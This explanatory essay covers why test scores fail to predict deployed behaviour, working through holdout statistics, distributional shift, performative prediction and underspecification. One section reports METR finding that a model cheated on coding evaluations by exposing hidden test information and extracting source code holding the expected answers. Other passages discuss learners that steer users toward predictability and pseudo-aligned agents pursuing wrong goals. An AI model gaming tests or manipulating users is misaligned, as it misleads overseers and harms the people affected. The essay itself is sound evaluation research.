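# Why good test results do not guarantee good behaviour in deployment: accuracy, induced change and the robust alignment of learned algorithms

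## What does a test score promise?

Machine learning makes computer programs from examples rather than from handwritten rules. To build a spam filter, for instance, a developer collects messages that people have already sorted and runs a training procedure that searches for a program that sorts them the same way. The resulting program, called a learned algorithm or model, turns an input into an output. Developers then score the model on examples not used in training, and they choose and publish models largely based on these scores. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split between training data and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

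A model with a good test score can still do badly in use because the people, images or requests it handles may differ from the test examples. Some may differ because of what the model did earlier. For example, a news recommender influences what people read, which in turn affects what they want to read next.

### One recommender, from training to deployment

A news website might want to show its readers the stories they are likely to open. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a similar example, in which developers measure a content recommender by how well it predicts clicks.

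The site keeps a log in which each entry records an input x (the site's information about a reader, plus two headlines that the page showed side by side) and a label y (the headline the reader clicked). A model takes x and predicts y. Training starts with a model that does little better than chance and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, until its predictions fit the log. The learner is the training procedure together with the model it adjusts. The distinction between model and learner matters because a site can freeze the model when it goes live or let the learner keep training on new clicks, and the two arrangements can behave quite differently.

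Scoring needs a loss, which is a number for how bad a single prediction is. Under the 0-1 loss a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0, so the average loss is simply the error rate. The risk of a model is its expected loss on a stated data distribution, meaning a stated mix of readers, headlines and clicks. For a model f and a distribution P,

Risk(f, P) = E[loss(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from P.

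The P matters. A model has no risk as such, only a risk on this mix or on that one.

Before training, the site sets aside 10,000 log entries. Afterwards it runs the model on them and counts 1,000 wrong predictions, a measured error of 10%. This fixed measure on fixed data is the test objective. Once the model goes live, the site puts the headline that the model ranks highest at the top of the page. The model's outputs now determine what readers see, which affects what they click tomorrow and whether they come back. A model that chooses actions in this way, and so affects the situations it encounters next, is a policy. Any prediction on the live site might change the data that follows, whereas no prediction during the test could change the next log entry.

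### What 10,000 held-out cases guarantee

The site cannot score the model on the training log, because the learner has already fitted the model to that log. As Raschka explains in the lecture slides *Model Evaluation 2*, error on the training set tends to underestimate the true error, while error on a test set is an unbiased estimate of it if the model and the test sample are chosen independently.

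How close does the estimate come? Write R for the true risk and R̂ for the measured error on n independent test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard theorem about averages of bounded quantities, gives

P(|R̂ − R| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / 2n) = √(3.689 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136.

That is just under 1.4 percentage points. The site measured an error of 10%, so the true error on this mix of readers lies between about 8.6% and 11.4%, unless the site drew one of the unlucky test sets, which turn up at most one time in twenty. The margin shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes 40,000 cases. The cases have to be independent. Ten thousand clicks by the same fifty readers carry much less information than ten thousand independent clicks.

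The inequality holds for any distribution and any model, from a ten-line rule to a network with a billion parameters. Because it is so general, its margin is somewhat wider than necessary. At a measured error near 10%, the usual normal approximation gives a margin of about 0.6 points. The inequality also concerns only the average error. An average of 10% could combine 4% on regular readers with 16% on occasional ones, and nobody could tell from the score.

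The 10% describes what happens after launch only if three premises hold. The developers must not have developed the model by repeatedly checking it against the test set. The loss must measure what they want. The cases in deployment must come from the same distribution as the test cases.

### Repeated looks

A test set becomes less reliable as developers reuse it. Suppose, as an extreme case, that readers choose between the two headlines by tossing a coin, so no model can truly beat 50%. A developer writes 1,000 random prediction rules and scores each on the same 10,000 cases. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and some slightly below. She keeps the first group, reverses the answers of the second, and takes a majority vote of all 1,000. The vote will score around 60% on the test set and 50% on new cases. Although she never saw the test answers, the 1,000 scores gave her enough information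 about them to raise her test score.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rates. If developers fix k models before seeing any results, all k measured errors stay within a margin of order √(log k / n). With Hoeffding's constants, testing 1,000 models instead of one widens the site's margin only from 1.4 points to 2.3. If developers choose each model in light of earlier scores, the bias can grow as fast as √(k/n), which is the growth the voting trick exploits. Ordinary practice is closer to this second case. As *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) points out, people propose new analyses after seeing the results of old ones, and they share and reuse datasets. *The reusable holdout* (Google Research, 2015) describes one remedy, which is to let developers query the test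 set only through a differentially private algorithm, whose answers barely depend on any single record.

Reusing test sets has done less damage in practice than the theory allows. Mania and colleagues describe how a team that included one of them, Benjamin Recht, built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that the field had reused for years. The team followed the original procedures closely. Scores generally dropped, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one, and the team found little or no overfitting from reuse. Mania and colleagues suggest this is because competing models make much the same predictions, so testing a thousand of them amounts to testing far fewer. The results are reassuring about how models rank, but less so about the scores themselves, which fell even though the team had deliberately imitated the old process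 to produce the new images.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl warn in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers sometimes optimise language models for benchmark performance in ways that do not carry over smoothly to real applications.

### A loss that measures something else

The news site measures clicks, but its owners may want satisfied readers, and a misleading headline attracts clicks while driving readers away. Adding test cases does not fix this, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

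A case from June 2026 shows that a test score can depend heavily on the scoring rule. METR, a research group in Berkeley, tests language models on software tasks and reports a "50% time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. When METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on this suite before the model's release, it detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. METR uses "cheating" to mean exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as set. In one task the model made intermediate submissions containing code that exposed information about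 the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

So what should such a run count as? METR tried three answers.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

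Every row uses the same model and the same runs, but the choice of scoring changes the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. Discarding the cheating runs is arguably the worst of the three choices, although it looks neutral, because it left METR with no data on several of the informative long tasks. That is why the interval stretches to more than five working years. Counting cheats as failures suits someone who wants to know how often the model will complete a task without cheating. It may understate what the model could do if it didn't cheat, which would also matter to someone worried about dangerous capabilities.

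METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. METR also notes that prompts and the exact wording of task instructions can influence how often a model cheats, so even the standard figure applies to a particular set-up.

### Cases from another distribution

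Developers often assume that training, test and run-time data are independent draws from the same distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this the "closed-world assumption" and gives the example of a vision model that learns from daytime images and then has to work at night. If the test also used daytime images, Hoeffding's inequality does not bound the model's error at night, even if the test was large and independent.

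A distributional shift is any difference between the distribution of the training or test data and the distribution in use. In covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs, P(x), changes. Under the strict definition that Hodge and colleagues use, the probability of each label given the input, P(y|x), stays the same. For example, a road at night contains the same kinds of object as it does by day, but their images differ in brightness and contrast. Hodge and colleagues also list more mundane causes, such as a camera that starts to blur, more fog than the designers planned for, or one software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit.

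For the news site, covariate shift means a different mix of readers or stories. Suppose half the cases in the test log came from regular readers, on whom the model errs 4% of the time, and half from occasional readers, on whom it errs 16% of the time. The overall error is then the measured 10%. If an election raises the share of cases from occasional readers to three quarters, the error rises to 13%. This is well outside the 1.4-point margin, even though the model is as accurate as before on each kind of reader.

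Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), meaning that the same input now goes with a different label. For example, a reader who never opened stories about cricket starts opening them when the local team reaches a final. The input x that the site records has not changed, but the old prediction is now wrong.

Tests of language-model agents, which work through long tasks on their own, have the same problem, because someone must choose the tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time for time horizons since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR (2026) thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and concluded that it is important to define the distribution one wants to measure. Such suites differ more from real work than they do from each other. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*,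 observes that benchmark tasks are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, whereas tasks at work often depend on other tasks and other people, and their goals may change during the work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research work was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for inference and serving systems. An average over one mix of those jobs is therefore weak evidence about success on another mix. OpenAI also estimated a 46% success rate in October 2026 for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such figures as evidence that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents can do on real research tasks. The size of the gap between benchmark results and real work remains uncertain, because OpenAI's and METR's estimates are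 based on different tasks and different ways of judging success, but its direction is what Lee's description would lead one to expect.

Two models with the same score can also perform differently under the same shift. A model has robust alignment if it keeps serving its intended purpose outside the training and test distributions, and the score alone cannot establish this.

### Shift that the model causes

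The shifts brought by the night, the election and the cricket final would have happened without the model. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction algorithm that is trained on summer data and then used when roads are snowy, which is also a distributional shift that the algorithm did not cause. Induced shift is distributional shift that the model's own outputs cause. Krueger and colleagues call it auto-induced distributional shift, and it is the central subject of the research on performative prediction that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys.

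On the news site, some of the shift is present on the first day. The old page layout determined which headlines readers saw, and therefore which cases entered the test log. The new model selects different headlines, so the live cases differ from the logged ones before any reader has changed. Then the readers change too. A recommender that favours inflammatory stories may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate ones away, which is an induced covariate shift. It can also change what a given person clicks, which is an induced concept shift. Krueger and colleagues cite evidence that exposure to a fake news story makes the story seem more accurate afterwards, and presumably more interesting, so showing it today raises the chance of a click on something similar next week.

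A site that watches only its error rate may mistake such a change for an improvement. In the earlier example, regular and occasional readers each account for half of the cases. If half of the occasional readers dislike what the model shows them and leave, 75 of every 100 cases remain, 50 from regular readers at 4% error and 25 from occasional readers at 16%. The error falls from 10% to 8%, but the model predicts neither group any better, and the site has lost a quarter of its traffic. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses "learning" to mean lowering the error by fitting the data as they are, and "steering" to mean lowering it by making the data easier to predict.

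## How does performance divide into accuracy and induced change?

A click predictor can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. In news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues would usually consider changing the users a form of cheating. Measuring how much each effect contributes to a score requires a way to describe the data that a model produces and one line of algebra.

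### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928 he argued that any economic forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and invalidated the forecast.

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, who studied prices, and Herbert Simon, who studied elections, replied in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even though it influences the outcome. Suppose a pollster publishes a predicted vote share ŷ, and the candidate's actual share is R(ŷ), where the response function R includes voters' reactions to the poll. The forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. Both shares lie between 0 and 1, so if R is continuous, the intermediate value theorem guarantees at least one such forecast. For example, a bandwagon effect might give R(ŷ) =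 0.3 + 0.5ŷ. The candidate would then get 50% if the pollster published 40%, but a forecast of 60% would come true.

This argument concerns a single published number, whereas a machine learning model makes a separate prediction for each person from that person's features. Often no setting of the model's parameters fits everyone, even before anyone reacts to its predictions.

Machine learning researchers approached the problem in two ways at about the same time. In *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a paper for a 2019 workshop on safe machine learning, Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues asked when a training procedure gives a learner a hidden incentive to change its own data. A University of Cambridge (2019) notice for a discussion of the paper illustrated the idea with a system that predicts when someone wants coffee. The system learns that the person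 drinks coffee in the morning, then starts waking them when they try to sleep in.

In February 2020 Juan Perdomo and three colleagues at Berkeley published *Performative Prediction*, which gave the field its general formalism. The name comes from the philosophy of language. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* explains, a performative utterance such as "I apologize" performs an act instead of describing one. The 2020 definitions are still in use, for instance in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (October 2026).

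### The distribution map

The distribution map D is a function that takes a model's parameters θ and returns D(θ), the data distribution that results from deploying that model. For the news site, D(θ) is the mix of readers, headlines and clicks that would result from using model θ to run the page.

The performative risk of a model is its risk on the distribution that its own deployment produces:

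PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The parameters appear twice in this formula because they determine the predictions and affect the data. A developer can also use a different model in each place, so that Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the risk of model θ on the data that model φ produces. Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2025) draw this as a landscape in *The Decoupled Risk Landscape in Performative Prediction*. One horizontal axis gives the model under evaluation, the other gives the model that the data react to, and the height is the risk. Training moves a point along the evaluation axis only, because the data stay the same while the developer adjusts the model. Deployment then moves the point along the data axis until the two models are the same. Performative risk is the height of the landscape along its diagonal.

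The map describes cause and effect. Perdomo and colleagues compare D(θ) to the result of an intervention, meaning the data that would result if someone set the parameters to θ and changed nothing else. If an election changes the readership in the same month as a launch, the map does not include that change.

In its basic form, the map also assigns each model a single distribution, whatever the site deployed before it. This assumption often fails for a real news site, since readers who left because of last year's recommender do not all come back on the day the site restores the previous one. Researchers have developed "stateful" versions in which the data also depend on earlier deployments.

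A further assumption is that people react to the model in use. Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues doubt that this holds for banks, which are unlikely to show applicants their real lending model. Their other example is a company that advertises one price and charges another, so demand depends partly on the advertised price.

### The identity

Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. The site has data from D(φ). It wants to know Risk(θ, D(θ)), the error it will see after the switch. Adding and subtracting Risk(θ, D(φ)) gives the identity in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey:

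PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The accuracy term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), is the candidate's risk on the data as they are. The shift term, in square brackets, is how much that risk changes when deploying the candidate alters the data. Both risks in the brackets are for the same model, so the difference comes entirely from the data.

The shift term is negative when deployment makes the task easier and positive when it makes the task harder. If a video site displays a clip prominently because its model predicts that a visitor will watch it, the visitor becomes more likely to do so, and the prediction becomes more likely to be correct. A navigation service can instead make its own task harder. It might recommend a small country road to people leaving a concert because the main road is partly blocked. If enough drivers follow the advice, the country road jams and the predicted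 travel time is wrong.

### A recommender that loses its hardest readers

Suppose the news site has 1,000 readers and makes one prediction per reader each round. Of these readers, 600 are type A, whose clicks are easy to predict, and 400 are type B, whose clicks are harder to predict. The old model is right for 90% of type A and 60% of type B. The new model is also right for 90% of type A, but only 55% of type B. After the site deploys the new model, many type B readers leave, and their share of the readership falls from 40% to 10%.

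Each model has an error rate on each readership, which makes four numbers:

| | Old readership (60% A, 40% B) | New readership (90% A, 10% B) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 22% | 13% |
| New model | 24% | 13.5% |

The new model's error on the old readership, for example, is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 45% = 24%.

The site's error falls from 22% to 13.5%, an improvement of 8.5 points. The accuracy term is 24%, which is 2 points worse than the old model's error on the same readers. The shift term is 13.5% − 24%, or −10.5 points. So the whole improvement comes from the change in readership, which hides a small loss of accuracy. No reader gets better predictions than before, and the type B readers who stay get worse ones.

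The old model made 540 correct predictions per round for type A readers and 240 for type B, or 780 in all. If all 600 type A readers stay and now make up 90% of the total, about 67 type B readers remain. The new model then makes 540 correct predictions for type A and about 37 for type B, or about 577 in all. The number of correct predictions has fallen by more than a quarter, even though the error rate has fallen by more than a third.

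The two measures differ because D(θ) is a probability distribution, which always sums to 1, however many readers are left. Risk is the loss per remaining case, so a reader who has left adds nothing to it. If the site counted each departed reader as an error in every round, it would record 423 errors per 1,000 original readers, and the launch would count as a failure.

### When the same people behave differently

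In that example, deployment changed who was reading, but not how either type behaved. The shift term can also come from changes in behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In a numerical version, every case has a feature X that is either +1 or −1. The model predicts that an event will happen with probability 0.5 + θX, and the event then happens with probability 0.5 + 0.2X + 0.1θX. The term 0.1θX is the prediction's influence on the outcome. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

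Suppose the model now in use has θ = 0 and predicts 50% for everyone. The data then show the event happening in 70% of cases with X = +1 and in 30% of cases with X = −1. A bit of algebra gives an accuracy term of 0.25 − 0.4θ + θ² and a shift term of −0.2θ². For two candidate models:

| Candidate | Predictions | Accuracy term | Shift term | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.20 | 70% and 30% | 0.2100 | −0.0080 | 0.2020 |
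| θ = 0.25 | 75% and 25% | 0.2125 | −0.0125 | 0.2000 |

Only the candidate with θ = 0.20 matches the existing data exactly. The candidate with θ = 0.25 predicts rates of 75% and 25%, which are too extreme for those data. After it is deployed, the event rates move to 72.5% and 27.5%, which makes individual outcomes less random and so easier to predict. Its predictions are still too extreme, but it has a lower loss than the more accurate model, and the lowest performative risk of any model of this form.

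The differences in this example are small because the influence is weak. They still show that a developer who fits the existing data as well as possible may not get the best deployed score, even if she has unlimited data and makes no mistakes.

### The split depends on the reference

The site could also split its 8.5-point improvement in the opposite order, counting the change in readership first and the change of model second. In the table of error rates, the old model's error falls from 22% on the old readership to 13% on the new one, so the change in readership now accounts for 9 points of improvement. Replacing the model on the new readership then raises the error by 0.5 points, from 13% to 13.5%.

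| Order of comparison | Change of model | Change of readership | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first, then readership | 2 points worse | 10.5 points better | 8.5 points better |
| Readership first, then model | 0.5 points worse | 9 points better | 8.5 points better |

The two answers differ by 1.5 points because the effects interact. Poor predictions for type B matter less to the average once most of type B has gone. The new model is 5 points worse on type B, and the share of type B falls by 30 points, so the difference is 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.015.

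Neither order is more correct. The site could average the two and attribute a loss of 1.25 points to the model and a gain of 9.75 to the shift, but it would never observe either figure. The order in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's identity is more practical because the site can estimate the accuracy term before it launches anything. The reverse order starts with the old model's error on the new readership, which nobody knows until that readership exists.

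The decomposition depends on the baseline as well as the order. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) stated the same identity earlier, in *Performative Power*, and noted that it holds for any choice of baseline φ. Suppose an older recommender had produced an even split between type A and type B. The new model's error on that split would be 27.5%, so the shift term would be −14 points instead of −10.5, even though the new model and its final error of 13.5% would be the same.

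A natural baseline might be the absence of any model. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that Perdomo and colleagues do not consider that case, so their framework does not define the effect of deploying a model compared with deploying none. The identity still holds if data from a period without any model replace D(φ), but a site that has used recommenders for ten years may not have such data. A claim such as "most of the improvement came from changing the users" means little until someone states the baseline and the order.

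### How large can the shift term be?

If deployment could change the data without limit, a low accuracy term would guarantee very little about performance in deployment. A bound on the change in the data gives a bound on the shift term, but the right bound depends on how the data change.

The total variation distance between two distributions, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, then

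|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ TV(D(θ), D(φ)).

Turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability from some cases to others, and the total variation distance is the amount that has to move. Moving an amount m changes the risk by at most m, which happens when it all goes from cases with loss 1 to cases with loss 0, or the reverse.

On the news site, 30% of the probability moves from type B to type A. If readers of each type behave as before, the total variation distance is at most 0.3, so the shift term cannot exceed 30 points in either direction. The actual shift term is −10.5 points, because the new model's error rates on the two types differ by 35 points and 0.30 × 0.35 = 0.105. The shift term would reach 30 points only if the model were always right about type A and always wrong about type B.

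This bound is of little use if many people each change slightly. Perdomo and colleagues simulate a bank that predicts loan defaults for 18,357 applicants. To look safer, the applicants adjust some of their features, such as how many credit lines they have open and how heavily they use them. If every applicant changes these numbers by a tiny amount, almost no record is identical to one in the old data. The total variation distance may then be close to 1, its maximum, even though the applicants have barely changed.

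The Wasserstein-1 distance, also called the earth mover's distance, handles such cases better. If we picture each distribution as a pile of earth, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth times how far it travels. If every applicant's record moves by 0.01, the distance is at most 0.01.

Perdomo and colleagues use it to define sensitivity. A distribution map is ε-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

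W₁(D(θ), D(φ)) ≤ ε · ‖θ − φ‖,

where W₁ is the Wasserstein-1 distance and ‖θ − φ‖ is the ordinary distance between the two sets of parameters. In other words, similar models produce similar data, and ε determines how similar. If ε is 0, every model produces the same data and the shift term vanishes. In the bank simulation, a model with weights θ on the adjustable features causes each applicant to change those features by −εθ. Two different models therefore leave the same applicant in positions that differ by ε times the difference between their weights, which satisfies the definition.

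To get from data to risk, the loss must also change gradually. A loss is L-Lipschitz in the data if moving a case by a distance d changes its loss by at most L × d. Combining the two conditions gives

|Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))| ≤ L · ε · ‖θ − φ‖.

With L = 2, ε = 0.1 and two models 0.25 apart, the shift term is at most 0.05 in size. If the new model has a risk of 0.20 on the existing data, its performative risk lies between 0.15 and 0.25. A developer can use such intervals to rule out bad candidates without deploying them. Every past deployment gives another interval for the same candidate.

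The bound does not cover ordinary error rates, because the 0-1 loss jumps from 0 to 1 when a prediction turns from right to wrong and so is not Lipschitz in general. The value of ε also depends on how people react, which a developer seldom knows in advance. In large neural networks, quite different parameters may give the same predictions, so the distance between parameters can be a poor guide to how much the predictions differ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that defines sensitivity by the distance between predictions instead.

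Hardt and colleagues give another bound on the possible gain from steering. They define a firm's performative power, P, as the largest average change in people's data that the firm could cause by deploying any of its available models. If a firm trains a model on its current data, that model's performative risk is at most 4LP higher than that of any other model the firm could have chosen. The factor is 4 because the data under any two models are at most 2P apart, and the proof uses that fact once for each of the two models it compares.

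A firm with little performative power can therefore gain little from steering. In the paper's theoretical model of a market, a monopoly can have considerable performative power, while two firms that offer perfectly interchangeable services have none. Real users rarely switch as freely as the model assumes, so competition between real platforms presumably reduces this power without eliminating it.

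### Why old data give only the accuracy term

The site's test log is a sample from D(φ). When developers run the new model on this log, its average loss estimates the accuracy term, Risk(θ, D(φ)), and Hoeffding's inequality applies as usual. The shift term also involves Risk(θ, D(θ)), but the log contains no sample from D(θ) because nobody has deployed θ yet.

More data from the same source would not help. Suppose three towns have news sites with identical logs. In the first town, type B readers dislike the new model and fall to 10% of the readership, so the model's deployed error is 13.5%. In the second, nobody leaves and the error is 24%. In the third, type A readers leave, type B rises to 90% and the error is 41.5%. Any calculation that uses only the logs gives the same result in all three towns, so it cannot give the correct deployed error for all of them.

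Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues therefore say that performative risk is not a valid evaluation metric right after training. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) calls the missing element counterfactual extrapolation, an account of how the data would change if the parameters changed.

Old data can be enough if someone supplies that account. Suppose the site knew that type B would fall from 40% to 10% of readers. It could then weight each type A case in the log by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5 and each type B case by 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The new model's weighted error on the old log would be 1.5 × 0.6 × 10% + 0.25 × 0.4 × 45% = 13.5%, which equals its performative risk.

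*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses this kind of reweighting to estimate performative risk from the initial data alone. The method requires assumptions strong enough to determine the weights, and deployment must not create kinds of cases that were impossible before. In an ordinary distributional shift, such as from day to night, developers can estimate the weights from a sample of the new distribution. Under performativity, the new distribution depends on which model they choose, so each candidate would need its own sample.

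The other way to learn about the shift is to cause some of it with an A/B test, in which a site gives the new model to a random group of readers and compares them with readers who still have the old one. Outside events such as an election affect both groups, so the test can separate the model's influence from theirs, which a before-and-after comparison cannot do. However, a two-week test will miss readers who take three months to leave.

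Once the new model is live, the site can observe all of the new data as well as the new model's score on them, so it can also run the old model on those data. This fills in the last cell of the table of error rates.

### Is the identity only a tautology?

The identity adds and subtracts the same number, so it holds for any model and any data, and no experiment could refute it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner themselves call it a tautology, and one could object that this makes it trivial.

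The objection is correct, but the identity is still useful because it separates the part of deployed performance that a test has measured from the part that remains unknown, which can change a decision. Hardt and colleagues distinguish ex-ante optimisation, which means choosing a model by its performance on existing data, from ex-post optimisation, which means choosing by performance after deployment. On the news site, a developer optimising ex ante would keep the old model, because 22% is lower than 24%, but would pick the new model if optimising ex post, because 13.5% is lower than 22%. A developer who asks for "the model with the lowest error" could mean either.

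We cannot infer intent from the identity. Perhaps the new model's weaker recommendations bored the type B readers, and nobody foresaw that they would leave. Perhaps a learner that kept training on live clicks began to favour recommendations that drove them away. Or perhaps a manager expected them to leave and approved the launch for that reason. The shift term is −10.5 points in all three cases. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's word "steering" can mislead here because it suggests that someone is directing the change deliberately. Whether a learner acts on its influence over its data depends on how developers train it, and we cannot determine this from the size of the shift term alone.

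The sign of the shift term also doesn't show whether the change was good. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accurate predictions from the desire to bring about a particular outcome, and these can conflict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give those students extra help. When the help works, students who were predicted to drop out graduate instead, so the model's error rises even though the schools got the outcome they wanted.

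## Why can models with the same test score behave differently in use?

Suppose the news site trains its recommender twice on the same log and gets two models, each with a measured error of 10%. The first has learned that a certain group of readers likes sport. The second has learned that these readers click headlines with numbers in them, because nearly every sports headline in the log gave the score. If the editors then stop putting scores in headlines, the first model will still recommend sport to these readers, but the second will start recommending stories about house prices, because those headlines contain numbers.

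The log contained too few cases in which the two rules gave different answers, and the test set came from the same log, so it also had too few. The change was not induced shift, because neither model caused it.

### Fifty networks with one score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. A training pipeline, the whole procedure that turns data into a model, is underspecified if it could return many models with about the same risk on the training distribution. This is harmless if the models also agree on data outside that distribution. If they don't, behaviour on that data depends on a more or less arbitrary choice of which model the pipeline returns.

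The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person passes the disease on at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. Early on, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts contain no other information about β and D. The growth rate is 0.2 per day both when β = 0.7 and D = 2 and when β = 0.3 and D = 10, so both settings fit the first weeks equally well. But at the epidemic's peak, about 4.5% of the population is infected at once if D = 2, and about 30% if D = 10. D'Amour and colleagues found that the forecast depended on the value of D that the fitting procedure happened to start from.

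They then looked for the same effect in large neural networks. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. They scored every copy on ordinary ImageNet images, on artificially degraded versions of the same images, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

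| Images | Mean accuracy of the 50 models | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Two copies of a model, one a standard deviation below the mean and one a standard deviation above, would score 75.8% and 76.0% on ordinary images, but 17.3% and 22.1% on pixelated ones. The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images, so random variation in individual answers would produce a spread of only about 0.2 percentage points.

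Picking the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. For every kind of degraded image, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on the degraded images was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A test score is a reasonable guide when the models' scores are far apart. Benjamin Recht and his colleagues compared models of very different quality on a new ImageNet test set they had built, and found that models with better scores on the old test also did better on the new one. D'Amour and colleagues find the same pattern when models differ that much. A larger model with extra training data averaged 86.2% on ordinary images and 55.5% on pixelated ones, far ahead of ResNet-50 on both. But a developer choosing among finalists is often comparing nearly equal scores, and the test score is then a poor guide.

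The problem also appeared in a medical system. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting values for the last stage of training. In two of these copies, a given level of confidence corresponded to nearly the same rate of disease when the photographs came from types of camera in the training data. The rates were quite different for a type of camera absent from that data, and a clinic using that camera could have received either copy.

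D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from an older explanation of such failures, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. They cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected some of the doctors' judgement, so a classifier that ignored them would have scored worse. Every well-trained classifier would then share the flaw, and a developer could reduce it only by accepting a lower test score or changing the data. When a pipeline is underspecified, a better model with the same test score already exists, but nothing in the pipeline favours it. D'Amour and colleagues therefore examine how much identically trained models differ in use, as well as the average drop in performance.

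### Robust alignment and pseudo-alignment

Underspecification can leave open which goal a model pursues, as well as how accurate it is on blurred photographs. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example. A developer trains an agent to navigate mazes and rewards it for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. If the developer later puts the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a blue door, or it may go just as efficiently to a red object.

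They call the agent robustly aligned in the first case and pseudo-aligned in the second. Strictly, they define these terms only for a mesa-optimiser, a learned model that itself searches possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. Such a model is robustly aligned if its internal objective matches the training objective across distributions, and pseudo-aligned if the two match on past training data but not reliably on future data.

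Whether a model performs such a search depends on its internal workings, so good results alone don't prove that it does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without optimising anything, because the optimising was done by the person who designed it. The news site's number model probably doesn't search for anything either. It can still go wrong in the way the red-door agent does, so it is useful to define robust alignment and pseudo-alignment by behaviour. As before, a model is robustly aligned if it continues to serve the intended objective on unfamiliar inputs. It is pseudo-aligned if it serves that objective on training and test inputs but not on others.

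A model can do poorly on new inputs without pursuing a different objective. *2-D Robustness*, a 2019 note by Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, separates two kinds of failure. A model's capabilities may fail to carry over, so that it breaks, or they may carry over while its objective does not, so that it competently achieves the wrong thing. Mikulik therefore describes robustness by two quantities, one for capability and one for alignment.

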